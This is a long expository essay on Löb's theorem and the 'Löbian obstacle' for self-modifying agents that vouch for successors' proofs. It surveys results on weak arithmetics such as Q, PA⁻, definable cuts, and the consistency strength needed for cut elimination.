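The proof also uses a self-referential sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, which reads "if T proves L, then φ". Such a sentence exists for every φ, by a construction similar to the one that lets a program use its own code.

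Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each line below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Choice of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Distributivity, from line 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | Distributivity |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
| 7 | □L → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
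| 8 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 9 | □L → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | Line 9 and the choice of L |
| 11 | □L | Necessitation, from line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, whether or not T proves □φ → φ. They show that if L is provable, so is φ. Only line 8 uses the assumption that T proves □φ → φ, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. T can then prove L, and therefore φ.

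Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's rule where φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's rule T also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory that meets the derivability conditions therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

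The twelve lines are easy to check, but showing that a particular formula □ meets the conditions is laborious. Bailitis and colleagues found only one earlier machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, which Lawrence Paulson completed in Isabelle in 2015, and they extended it to Löb's theorem. They also tried the shortcut that Kirst and Peters had taken for Q, which is to assume that every function is computable. This assumption yields a formula that T proves to hold of a sentence exactly when T proves that sentence. That is enough for Gödel's first theorem but not for Löb's, which also requires T to prove general facts about the formula, such as distributivity.

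### What self-trust would cost the parent

By Löb's rule, if T proves □(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G) for a particular code b, then T already proves D(b) → G.

The same holds for all the codes together. Suppose T proves the trust statement. A proof of "for every b, D(b) → G" would yield a proof of D(b) → G for each b, and by the trust statement each of these would be true. So T proves that if "for every b, D(b) → G" is provable, it is true. By Löb's rule, T proves "for every b, D(b) → G".

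The parent can prove the trust statement only if it can prove its target anyway, so the trust statement never helps it do so. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it stops the parent from approving a successor merely because the successor acts on proofs in T. The parent can still approve a successor whose behaviour it can verify in some other way.

A designer could add the trust statement to T as an axiom. The new axiom would have to refer to the enlarged theory, since both agents now use that theory, and self-reference makes this possible. The enlarged T then proves D(b) → G for every code, including those that jam the valve. The successor enters whichever code comes up first in the list of theorems. If that code jams the valve, T proves that the successor enters it, that the valve therefore closes, and that the valve stays open, so T is inconsistent. If the code closes the valve, it does so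 only by luck, because the successor's test would have accepted any code.

D(b) → G has one loophole. An implication is true when its first half is false, so T may correctly prove D(b) → G for a bad code by showing that the successor never enters it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version without the loophole. Its agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the default. This avoids the loophole because expected utility has a value even for actions the agent never takes. If T proved the trust statement for these comparisons, it would prove that every available action is at least as good as the default, whatever the default was.

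The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it proves the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as an agent whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. It cannot justify a rewrite into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It also has trouble showing that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof that happened to recommend the best possible action. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove its own theory consistent.

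Fallenstein and Soares also describe the procrastination paradox, a failure that an agent could fall into even if it doesn't use formal proofs. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a good argument that it will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. This reasoning uses only the agent's trust in its later judgement, which suggests that refusing such trust has some value. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot justify waiting on these grounds, so it presses the button.

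### Accepting a proof and endorsing every proof

An agent can still use a proof that somebody else found. If the successor sends the parent a complete proof of φ, the parent can check it line by line, and has then itself proved φ in T. It can do this for any number of proofs, one at a time. But it cannot prove the general statement that all such proofs, including those it has not seen, lead to true conclusions.

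Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) takes up an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which a machine may act once it has verified a sentence A. Its assistant, which only searches for proofs and uses the same theory, reports that it has proved A. Even if the machine fully believes the report, this establishes only that A is provable (□A), not A itself. The machine therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

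The designer of an assistant can solve this by changing the rules so that a proof of □A licenses whatever a proof of A licenses. But Weaver shows that this does not cover general statements. Let A(g) be "the number g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every case of A(g) is provable in T. If g doesn't code such a proof, a calculation proves A(g), and if g does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). Yet T does not prove "for every g, A(g)", because that is Con(T). An agent that needs the general statement therefore cannot prove it, even though it has proved that each case is provable.

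A successor that acts for itself creates a harder problem than an assistant does, because the parent must endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver notes that a parent could avoid this by letting the successor think but not act. The parent would then have to carry out every action itself, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor.

Software engineers can already build self-modifying systems that accept proofs one at a time. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can change the interpreter that runs them, provided each change comes with a proof that a small trusted checker accepts. In one example, a program makes the normally meaningless expression (2 3 4) evaluate to the product 24. The checker accepts the change because it comes with a proof that everything that worked before still works the same way. It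 rejects a change that would double every numerical result, since no such proof exists. Because the checker verifies each proof, a language model can propose changes without having to be trusted.

In Amin's system the checking rules can change too, but only if a checker one level up approves. She leaves open which combinations of system and checker are impossible in principle. The Löbian obstacle is a natural candidate for such a limit. It would arise if a checker had to approve a replacement solely because the replacement accepts only proofs in the checker's own theory.

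*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the problem arises from looking for trust inside the agent's logic. An agent that acts on its logic must already believe, outside that logic, that the logic is sound. The essay argues that this belief extends to proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic, so the obstacle disappears.

As the objection says, any agent that acts on T relies on T. But if a belief affects which successors the parent approves, it is one of the parent's working assumptions, and we can write it down. The parent then reasons in T plus "T is sound", and it can approve a successor that reasons in T alone. For that successor to approve its own successors in the same way, it must also believe that T is sound. The parent would then have to trust T plus "T is sound", and its belief that T is sound doesn't cover that stronger theory.

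### How much the argument claims

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that this difficulty will block the development of AI, and they do not expect real agents to be theorem provers. MIRI also thinks real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but calls proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Yudkowsky defends the simplification by comparing it to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't describe even the unlimited player would be confused about the game and have little hope of building one that runs on limited computing power.

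He also starts with proofs because small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each modification carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, an agent that modifies itself 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A proof from true axioms carries no such risk for the property it establishes, although the agent's model of its hardware and surroundings can still be wrong. Fallenstein and Soares therefore expect self-improving systems to use formal logic to prove properties of their successors' source code, where very high confidence is needed, but not to reason about the physical world.

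Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the universe is finite, so definitions of AI can be limited to finite sets, which avoids the problems of infinite ones. This restriction again amounts to a fixed horizon, and the parent would still need some feasible argument that the successor's reasoning is reliable.

The same obstacle arises when □ means knowledge or belief instead of formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, satisfy the same three conditions. These logics usually also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema with "knows" in place of "proves". For belief, they usually assume only that an agent doesn't believe a contradiction. Either assumption makes the logic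 inconsistent once the agent can form self-referential sentences such as L, and for belief this follows from the derivation of Gödel's second theorem. Designers of such models can avoid the inconsistency by dropping one of the assumptions.

The argument applies only to formal theories that satisfy the three conditions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state Löb's theorem for theories at least as powerful as PA. The twelve-line proof does not use induction, but the usual arguments for distributivity and internal necessitation do. Their statement therefore leaves open whether an agent that reasons in a weaker theory, such as Q, could prove its successor's proofs trustworthy.

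## Does the obstacle already arise in Q, where the usual proof fails?

The obstacle already arises in Q. Q proves "if φ is provable in Q, then φ" only when it already proves φ, so an agent that reasoned in Q could not approve its successor's proofs as a whole either. The usual twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem does not establish this, because Q probably fails two of the three derivability conditions that the proof relies on. Logicians found another method in 1976 and a more powerful one in 1985.

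### What Q cannot prove about its own proofs

Necessitation holds for Q because it requires only that Q prove every true Σ1 sentence. Distributivity and internal necessitation are harder because they are claims about all proofs, including any that extra objects like a and b might code.

To prove distributivity, Q would have to prove that any two proofs can be joined. With Heck's hexadecimal codes, this means multiplying the code of one proof by a power of 16 to make room for the other. Q can do this for any two particular proofs. But the usual argument uses induction to show that a suitable power of 16 always exists and that the combined list still reads correctly.

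The model with a and b shows how coding can fail without induction. In this model, adding an ordinary number to a gives a, so Hetzl's pairing function gives ⟨a, 0⟩, ⟨a, 1⟩, ⟨a, 2⟩ and so on the same code. We cannot recover the pair from that code. *On Q* proves that, in a strong sense, no definition of pairing works in Q.

Internal necessitation requires even more, because a proof that verifies another proof is usually much longer than the original. Without these two conditions, the twelve-line argument gets no further than line 2.

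It is unclear whether Q fails both conditions. In *The Second Incompleteness Theorem for Weak Theories*, Zach writes that internal necessitation fails because Q lacks induction, but he leaves open whether distributivity does. In *Derivability conditions for Robinson arithmetic*, Mummert (2010) asked other logicians on a mailing list whether anyone had published a proof that one of the conditions fails. Enayat (2010) posted a reply from Albert Visser of Utrecht University, who did not think anyone had. Visser guessed that both conditions fail for every reasonable way of writing □. He added that the question is underspecified, since Q does not prove that even slightly different versions of □ are equivalent.

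Full induction is not necessary. Visser's student Andre van Kooij found a theory with induction only for bounded formulas that proves all three conditions for its own provability predicate. But he needed an unusual way of coding formulas and a different proof of internal necessitation.

The failure of the textbook proof does not settle whether Q proves Con(Q) with the ordinary □, so that question needed a separate answer. For some formulas that are true of exactly the theorems of T, T proves the corresponding consistency statement. J. Barkley Rosser's version of provability, for example, means roughly "some number codes a proof of φ, and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation". If T is consistent, this is true of exactly the sentences that T proves. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs Rosser predicates that satisfy Hilbert and Bernays's older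 derivability conditions, and shows that those conditions do not guarantee that consistency is unprovable.

### A model that contains a proof of a contradiction

Bezboruah and Shepherdson (1976), in *Gödel's Second incompleteness theorem for Q*, built a model of Q in which some object codes a proof of a contradiction. Con(Q) is false in that model, so Q does not prove Con(Q).

Their model also satisfies PA⁻, which adds to Q the familiar algebraic laws, such as x + y = y + x, and the usual facts about order and subtraction. PA⁻ still has no induction. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, explains the construction through a toy theory he calls BeSh. It has only two sentences, ⊥ (a contradiction, such as 0 = 1) and ⊥ → ⊥. Its only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its only rule is that ⊥ follows from ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥.

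BeSh is obviously consistent. Any ⊥ in a proof must follow from an earlier ⊥, so a proof, being a finite list, cannot have a first ⊥ and therefore cannot contain one. PA can carry out this argument because induction implies that any list containing ⊥ has a first ⊥.

In Bezboruah and Shepherdson's model, one object codes a list like this:

⊥ → ⊥, ⊥ → ⊥, ⊥ → ⊥, … … ⊥, ⊥, ⊥

The list starts with an endless run of axioms and ends with a run of ⊥ that has a last line but no first line. Every ⊥ comes after an axiom and another ⊥, so it follows by the rule. The list therefore satisfies the formula for being a proof, and its last line is a contradiction.

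PA⁻ therefore does not prove that BeSh is consistent. Q can also use ⊥ → ⊥ and the rule, so the same list counts as a proof of ⊥ in Q. This means PA⁻ doesn't prove Con(Q). Q doesn't prove it either, because PA⁻ proves everything Q proves.

Visser's own version of the theorem makes it easier to see how a list loses the point where the axioms stop. It codes each number n as a two-by-two matrix with rows (1, n) and (1, n + 1), and codes a list by multiplying the matrices in order. The list 1, 2 becomes the matrix with rows (2, 5) and (3, 8), while 2, 1 gives rows (3, 5) and (4, 7). Every list of ordinary numbers gets a different matrix.

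Let 1 be the code of ⊥ → ⊥ and 2 the code of ⊥. Visser starts with a model that satisfies every true sentence of arithmetic but contains infinitely large numbers. He takes a list of c axioms followed by d copies of ⊥, where c is infinitely large and d is larger than anything one can compute from c. In this model the list is not a proof, because the ⊥ just after the axioms has no ⊥ before it.

Visser then discards most of the model. He keeps only what addition, subtraction and multiplication can build from certain products that each combine a number from the matrix for the axioms with a number from the matrix for the copies of ⊥. The code of the whole list remains, because its entries are sums of such products, but one entry of the matrix for the axioms does not. In the smaller model, nothing codes the part of the list where the axioms end, so no ⊥ counts as the first. The smaller model still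 satisfies PA⁻ and every true sentence stating that an equation, an inequality or a combination of them holds for all numbers.

The method depends on how one codes lists. Bezboruah and Shepherdson used Gödel's β-function, which recovers each entry of a list as a remainder after division, and they sketched an argument for another coding. The method also works only for weak theories. If a theory proves that 2^x exists for every x and has induction for bounded formulas, none of its models can contain such a list.

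### Numbers that behave better

With his 1985 method, Pavel Pudlák finds a range of numbers about which Q proves much more than it can about numbers in general, without building a strange model.

Such a range is called a definable cut. It is a formula J(x) that Q proves to be true of 0, to be true of Sx whenever it is true of x, and to be true of everything below a number it is true of. The formula "x ≠ Sx" is an example:

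- It is true of 0, by axiom 1.
- If x ≠ Sx, then Sx ≠ SSx, by axiom 2.
- Suppose x ≠ Sx and y ≤ x, so that z + y = x for some z. If y were its own successor, axiom 5 would give x = z + y = z + Sy = S(z + y) = Sx, which is false. So y ≠ Sy.

In PA, induction would now show that every number is in the cut. Q cannot prove this, and in the model with the extra objects a and b, the cut contains neither. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) notes that every theory strictly weaker than PA has some non-trivial cut. But no cut omits an ordinary number, because Q proves J(0), J(1), J(2), and so on for each particular number.

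Logicians improve a cut by shortening it, a technique that Robert Solovay invented. Suppose I(x) is a cut, and we want a range inside it that is closed under addition, meaning that the sum of any two members is also a member. Let A(x) mean that u + (v + x) = (u + v) + x for all u and v. We then define J(x) to mean that:

- x is in I,
- A(x) is true, and
- y + x is in I for every y in I.

Zero satisfies J because adding it changes nothing. If x satisfies J, then so does Sx. For y in I, axiom 5 gives y + Sx = S(y + x), which is in I because I is closed under successor. The same axiom shows that A(Sx) follows from A(x).

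Now let x and z both satisfy J, and let y be in I. Then y + x is in I because x satisfies J, and (y + x) + z is in I because z satisfies J. By A(z), this equals y + (x + z). A few more regroupings prove A(x + z), and x + z is in I because x is in I and z satisfies J. So x + z satisfies J.

*The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics* (Franks 2005) uses a simpler definition, without A, for stronger theories that prove addition is associative. Q does not prove associativity in general, so J needs the extra condition.

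J might still omit a number below one of its members, and multiplication needs similar treatment. In a note, Visser builds a suitable cut by a series of such restrictions. The details are delicate, and Visser thinks the argument in the standard textbook is incomplete. He points to an almost gap-free version in Sterken's master's thesis, *Concatenation as a Basis for Q and the Intuitionistic Variant of Nelson's Classic Result* (2008).

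Shortening a cut can give us one closed under addition, multiplication and somewhat faster-growing functions, but not one closed under exponentiation. Given a cut I, we can find a cut J such that 2^x exists and is in I whenever x is in J. But 2^x may lie outside J, and shortening J again creates the same problem for the new cut.

### From a cut to Con(Q)

Gödel's reasoning does not need exponentiation. In the 1980s Samuel Buss introduced S¹₂, a theory of polynomial-time computations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. S¹₂ does not prove that 2 to the power x always exists, but it can formalize joining and checking proofs, and the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem works in it naturally. In Visser's statement of the theorem, any computably enumerable theory U that interprets S¹₂ + Con(U) is inconsistent.

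Pudlák proved that Q interprets S¹₂ on a definable cut J. The translation keeps zero, successor, addition and multiplication as they are, and replaces "every number" with "every number in J". We can now show that Q does not prove Con(Q):

1. Suppose Q proves Con(Q), so that Q proves that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in Q.
2. Then Q also proves that no number in J codes one. Checking a proof involves only numbers below some limit, and J contains everything below its members, so the check gives the same result in J.
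3. This is exactly the translation of Con(Q). Q therefore interprets S¹₂ + Con(Q).
4. By Gödel's theorem for S¹₂, Q is inconsistent. But Q's axioms are true of the natural numbers, so Q is consistent, and the supposition is false.

The same steps prove Pudlák's general theorem that no consistent, computably enumerable theory U interprets Q + Con(U). Q + Con(U) interprets S¹₂ + Con(U) on the cut, so if U interpreted Q + Con(U), it would also interpret S¹₂ + Con(U) and would therefore be inconsistent.

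By Pudlák's theorem, an agent's designers cannot find a translation of arithmetic into the agent's theory that makes both Q's seven axioms and the statement "this theory is consistent" provable.

### Why Q obeys Löb's rule

The parent agent's difficulty came from Löb's rule, and the unprovability of consistency is only one case of that rule. Visser points out that the cut argument shows that Q obeys the whole rule, something Bezboruah and Shepherdson's argument does not show.

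The idea is to apply the twelve-line proof to a different predicate. Let □ᴶφ mean "some number in J codes a proof of φ in Q". This predicate satisfies all three derivability conditions in Q:

- Necessitation: if Q proves φ, then a particular number codes the proof, and Q proves that this number is in J.
- Distributivity: S¹₂ can join two proofs together, so Q can do the same for proofs in J.
- Internal necessitation: Q proves □ᴶφ → □ᴶ□ᴶφ.

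Franks proves internal necessitation using a close relative of S¹₂ that Q also interprets on a cut. Suppose p is in J and codes a proof of φ. The stronger theory proves that Q can verify both that p codes this proof and that p is in J. To show that p is in J, Q can build p from its binary digits by repeated doubling, since J is closed under addition. The number of steps then grows only with the number of digits, whereas counting up to p by ones would take about p steps, too many for a theory without exponentiation. Together, these results give a proof in Q that J contains a proof of φ. Since the stronger theory holds on J, Q proves that this new proof is in J too.

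So if Q proves □ᴶφ → φ, the twelve-line proof shows that Q proves φ. Now suppose Q proves □φ → φ for the ordinary □. Any proof in J is a proof, so □ᴶφ implies □φ, and Q proves □ᴶφ → φ. Therefore Q proves φ. Löb's rule thus holds for ordinary provability in Q, even though the ordinary □ may fail two of the conditions.

To get the same result from models, we would need, for every sentence φ that Q does not prove, a model of Q in which φ is false but some object codes a proof of φ. Bezboruah and Shepherdson's method can produce such an object, since the strange list works with other sentences in place of ⊥. But the method does not let us ensure that φ is false in the model.

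There is also a shortcut that avoids Pudlák's cut. Edward Nelson's work had already shown that Q interprets S¹₂. If Q proved Con(Q), then S¹₂ would too, since it proves everything that Q does, and so Q would interpret S¹₂ + Con(Q). The shortcut shows that Q does not prove Con(Q), but as far as Visser knows, it doesn't give Pudlák's general theorem or Löb's rule.

### What an agent gains by giving up induction

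If the parent in the valve example and its successor both reason in Q, the trust statement is as useless to the parent as it was to one that reasons in a stronger theory, because Q also obeys Löb's rule. An agent that gives up induction therefore loses almost all its general knowledge about programs and still faces the obstacle.

Giving up only part of induction doesn't help either. The cut argument works for every computably enumerable theory that contains Q, so each of these theories obeys Löb's rule. Even adding exponentiation and induction for bounded formulas to Q is not enough to prove Con(Q), according to a 1987 result by Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris that Zach notes.

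A designer might instead ask the parent to trust only proofs whose codes lie in a cut J. This would exclude no proof that a real successor could find, since those proofs have ordinary numbers as codes and every cut contains all the ordinary numbers. But Löb's rule also holds for □ᴶ, so the parent faces the same obstacle with this weaker trust statement. Franks describes an even stronger result of Pudlák's: Q does not prove of any cut that the cut contains no proof of a contradiction.

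### Where Pudlák's theorem stops

The theory R, which contains facts about particular numbers but almost no general laws, is a borderline case for these results. PA⁻ proves all of R's axioms, so by Bezboruah and Shepherdson's theorem R does not prove Con(R), at least with the codings for which the theorem holds. But R interprets R + Con(R), provided that the limit of each bounded search in Con(R) is a variable, as in "every x ≤ y", and not a sum or product. Visser does not know whether this is still true without that condition.

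Visser showed in 2014 that R interprets every computably enumerable theory whose finite parts all have finite models. R + Con(R) is such a theory. Any finite set of R's axioms has a finite model, and it still has one when we add Con(R), because a finite structure contains only finitely many ordinary numbers and none of them codes a proof of a contradiction.

The same reasoning fails for Q because its axioms 1 and 2 require infinitely many numbers. Zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Visser (2020), in *The Second Incompleteness Theorem In General*, reports Fedor Pakhomov's observation that the theories in question interpret R together with any true Π1 sentence. They can therefore interpret R plus their own consistency, though they cannot interpret Q plus their own consistency.

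This is of little use to an agent. The translation changes which objects count as numbers, so the translated Con(R) need not mean that R is consistent. R also has too few general laws to derive a claim about every step of a successor's run from the consistency of a theory.

### Can Q express its own consistency?

Georg Kreisel had argued that in a theory as weak as Q, the formula Con(Q) does not express consistency, but only some algebraic property of numbers. Bezboruah and Shepherdson agreed that their theorem was "devoid of any philosophical interest" and presented it as a technical challenge. According to Zach's summary in *Is Con_Q provable in Q?* (2005), Kreisel held that a formula counts as a provability predicate for T only if T proves the derivability conditions for it.

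Perhaps the theorem shows only that Q is bad at describing proofs. The 1976 model makes this view attractive, because its "proof" of a contradiction is a list with no first ⊥, which nobody would accept as a proof.

Pudlák thought his method answered this worry. On his cut, Q has the resources of a much better theory, and he says all reasonable definitions of Con(Q) are equivalent in that theory. Q still does not prove that the cut contains no proof of a contradiction.

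Franks disagrees on two grounds. He argues that an interpretation does not preserve the meaning of the sentences it translates. PA, for instance, interprets PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If interpretations preserved meaning, PA would in effect prove its own inconsistency. Franks accepts that a cut is a more specific kind of interpretation, and he tries to take account of Pudlák's argument by proving internal necessitation for □ᴶ.

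He also denies that the reasonable definitions agree on the cut. A Herbrand proof replaces general statements with finitely many particular instances and then uses only propositional logic. Every statement with an ordinary proof also has a Herbrand proof, but the Herbrand proof may be so much longer that weak theories cannot prove that one always exists. Franks shows that for some cut K, Q proves that K contains no Herbrand proof of a contradiction from Q's axioms, but does not prove that K contains no ordinary proof of one. Whether Q proves its own consistency on K therefore depends on what we mean by a proof, and Franks concludes that Kreisel was right.

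Visser replies to Kreisel that the meaning of a sentence does not have to change with the theory we use to prove it. Kreisel seems to accept that Con(Q) can express Q's consistency when we work in PA. If so, we can keep that meaning and ask whether Q's axioms are enough to prove the sentence. Mathematicians routinely ask whether a theorem still has a proof without the axiom of choice, and nobody objects that the theorem then means something different. In his 2020 lecture Visser goes further and argues that nothing in a merely formal theory expresses anything until people use the theory to make statements.

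The derivability conditions are also a poor test of whether a formula expresses provability. The formula x = x satisfies all three because it is true of every sentence's code. Visser speculates that Kreisel came to insist on the conditions because of his earlier answer to Henkin's question. In 1953 Kreisel had shown that the answer depends on which provability predicate one picks, and Löb then found natural conditions that settle it.

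Visser's reply is enough for the agent argument. The designer decides what the symbols mean, and the parent acts only if it finds a proof of the sentence the designer specified. If Q doesn't prove that sentence, the parent doesn't act, whether or not the sentence has its usual meaning "in Q". The argument also doesn't need interpretations to preserve meaning, because Löb's rule for Q is a claim about what Q proves.

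But Franks's example matters to a designer, who can choose which kind of proof the successor accepts. If the successor accepts only Herbrand proofs, the parent needs a different trust statement, and the results about ordinary proofs do not automatically apply. Some theories can prove their own consistency for restricted kinds of proof. The drawback of using only Herbrand proofs is that combining a proof of φ → ψ with one of φ can produce an enormously longer proof of ψ.

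The choice of coding could matter too. Pudlák's argument works for a wide range of codings, but Visser says nobody has worked out systematically which ones. For example, he leaves open whether Pudlák's result holds for a coding by Solomon Feferman in which the negation of a formula with code x has the code 2 · 3ˣ, so the codes of repeated negations grow extremely fast. A designer can avoid this uncertainty by choosing an ordinary coding.

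### Open questions about PA⁻

PA⁻ is better than Q for studying which derivability conditions still hold without induction. If we choose the coding carefully, for instance with Visser's matrices, PA⁻ satisfies necessitation and distributivity, obeys Löb's rule by the cut argument, and lacks only internal necessitation.

Visser partly makes up for it with a second predicate, □•, defined in terms of itself so that □•φ is equivalent to □(φ ∧ □•φ), meaning that PA⁻ proves both φ and □•φ. This predicate satisfies all the usual laws of provability, including internal necessitation. The laws for □ and □• together form a system he calls Well-foundedness Logic. In this system, any two sentences that are each equivalent to their own unprovability are equivalent to each other, as they are in PA. Unlike PA, however, the system does not prove that such a sentence is equivalent to the consistency statement.

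Visser conjectures that Well-foundedness Logic contains every general law about □ and □• that PA⁻ can prove. He also conjectures that if PA⁻ proves □φ → □ψ, then it proves φ → ψ.

If the conjecture about □φ → □ψ is true, internal necessitation fails in PA⁻ for the sentence Con(PA⁻). Let φ be Con(PA⁻) and let ψ be □φ. If PA⁻ proved □φ → □□φ, then by the conjecture it would also prove φ → □φ, meaning that if PA⁻ is consistent, it proves its own consistency. This implication is false, because PA⁻ is consistent but does not prove Con(PA⁻). Since PA⁻ proves no false sentences about the natural numbers, it does not prove φ → □φ, and so, given the conjecture, it does not prove □φ → □□φ either.

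As a first step, Visser suggests changing his model so that the strange list proves a Gödel sentence (one equivalent to its own unprovability) instead of ⊥. He asks whether the new model would also contain a proof of ⊥.

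## How much stronger must a parent be than the successor it vouches for?

A parent agent needs a theory far stronger than Q to prove even that Q is consistent. In *On the scheme of induction for bounded arithmetic formulas* (1987), Wilkie and Paris showed that IΔ₀ + exp does not prove Con(Q), the statement that no proof in Q ends in a contradiction. IΔ₀ + exp consists of Q, induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, and the axiom that xʸ exists for all x and y. It proves the familiar laws of algebra and can describe formulas and proofs without the difficulties that Q has. An agent that reasoned in it could still prove a great deal about Q's proofs.

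### Where the consistency proof gets stuck

We usually show that a theory is consistent by going through an arbitrary proof line by line. The axioms are true and the rules lead from true lines to true lines, so by induction every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, no proof contains it. To carry out this argument inside arithmetic, we need a formula that means "line x is true". Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all formulas of arithmetic. There is a truth definition for formulas up to any fixed complexity, but a proof of 0 = 1 in Q could contain formulas of any complexity.

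The complex formulas enter as lemmas. A proof may establish φ and then derive ψ from it, and φ can be far more complicated than ψ. Logicians call this use of a lemma a cut (unrelated to a definable cut, which is a range of numbers). Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s how to turn any proof into one without cuts. A cut-free proof from Q's axioms contains only pieces of those axioms and of the conclusion, with particular terms filled in, so a single truth definition covers every line.

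IΔ₀ + exp can carry out the line-by-line argument for proofs of this simple kind. *Separating Bounded Arithmetics by Herbrand Consistency* (2010) gives the result for Herbrand proofs, which also do without lemmas: IΔ₀ + exp proves that no Herbrand proof derives a contradiction from Q's axioms. To prove Con(Q) from this, IΔ₀ + exp would have to prove that every ordinary proof has a cut-free version.

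That is too much for it, because cut-free proofs can be enormous. Removing a lemma means proving it again wherever the original proof used it. Removing all the most complex lemmas can make a proof of length n grow to about 2ⁿ, and the new proof still contains lemmas one level simpler. Removing those adds another exponential, and so on. Buss shows in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* that this growth is unavoidable: for some proofs, the number of stacked exponentials equals the depth of the original formulas minus a constant.

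An example that goes back to Robert Solovay shows how much lemmas can shorten a proof. The sequence starts with 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 2ˣ, giving 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits. *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic* (Buss 1998) shows that S¹₂ can prove that the kth number in such a sequence exists, with a proof whose length grows only polynomially with k. A cut-free proof, which can't use lemmas, would have to build up to the number directly, and its length would be a stack of exponentials only a few levels lower than the number's.

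Superexponentiation is the function that takes k to a stack of k exponentials. IΔ₀ + exp proves that we can exponentiate three times, or thirty, because each case takes a fixed number of uses of one axiom. It does not prove that we can do so k times for every k. As a result, it proves Q consistent only in stages. A formula is Σₖ if it has at most k alternating blocks of "some number" and "every number", starting with "some number". For each particular k, IΔ₀ + exp proves that no proof whose formulas are all Σₖ derives a contradiction from Q. An agent reasoning in IΔ₀ + exp could therefore prove that a successor reasoning from Q would never derive a contradiction if its proofs used only Σ₃₀ formulas.

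### Why no cleverer proof works

Buss's version of Wilkie and Paris's argument shows that no other method can succeed where this one fails. The argument uses the theory S₂, which extends S¹₂ with induction for all bounded formulas. Let "level k" be the statement that no proof in S₂ whose formulas are all Σₖ ends in a contradiction.

1. Suppose S₂ + exp proves some sentence of the same form as Con(S₂), saying that every number passes a simple test. The proof uses exponentiation only a fixed number of times, so S₂ alone proves that x passes the test whenever a certain fixed stack of exponentials over x exists.
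2. For each particular x, S₂ has a short proof that this stack exists. If x were a counterexample, S₂ could therefore prove that x passes the test, and it could also prove by calculation that x fails. This would be a contradiction using formulas of limited complexity. So the sentence follows from level k, for some k.
3. No level implies all the levels above it, by a version of Gödel's second theorem.
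4. If S₂ + exp proved Con(S₂), then by steps 1 and 2 some level k would imply Con(S₂). But Con(S₂) implies every level, which contradicts step 3.

So S₂ + exp does not prove Con(S₂). It does not prove Con(Q) either, because Q interprets S₂, and S¹₂ can prove that any contradiction in S₂ would translate into a contradiction in Q.

Because of the translation, a parent that can prove Con(Q) needs almost nothing more to prove Con(S₂), so it may as well build a successor that reasons in S₂, which can do far more than one that reasons in Q. But this does not extend to exponentiation. Wilkie and Paris also showed that IΔ₀ + exp does not prove "if IΔ₀ is consistent, then so is IΔ₀ + exp".

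### Which theory is enough?

IΔ₀ + superexp adds to IΔ₀ the axiom that superexponentiation always has a value. According to Buss, it proves the cut-elimination theorem, and therefore Con(IΔ₀). Con(Q) follows, since IΔ₀ contains Q. rgheck (2010), in *Gentzen and finitism*, cites Hájek and Pudlák's textbook for the same result about Q. No weaker axiom would be enough to prove cut elimination. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) notes that the theorem is equivalent to the superexponentiation axiom over elementary arithmetic, which is essentially IΔ₀ + exp.

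IΔ₀ + superexp is not the weakest theory that proves Con(Q), since a designer could add Con(Q) to IΔ₀ + exp as an axiom. The result is weaker than IΔ₀ + superexp because adding a true Π1 axiom never lets a theory prove that faster-growing functions always have values. But this parent would assume that Q is consistent, while a parent using IΔ₀ + superexp could prove it without taking it as an axiom.

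PA is stronger than all of these theories. Let IΣₙ be Q plus induction for Σₙ formulas only. Buss sketches how IΣₙ₊₁ proves Con(IΣₙ) for each n from 1 upwards:

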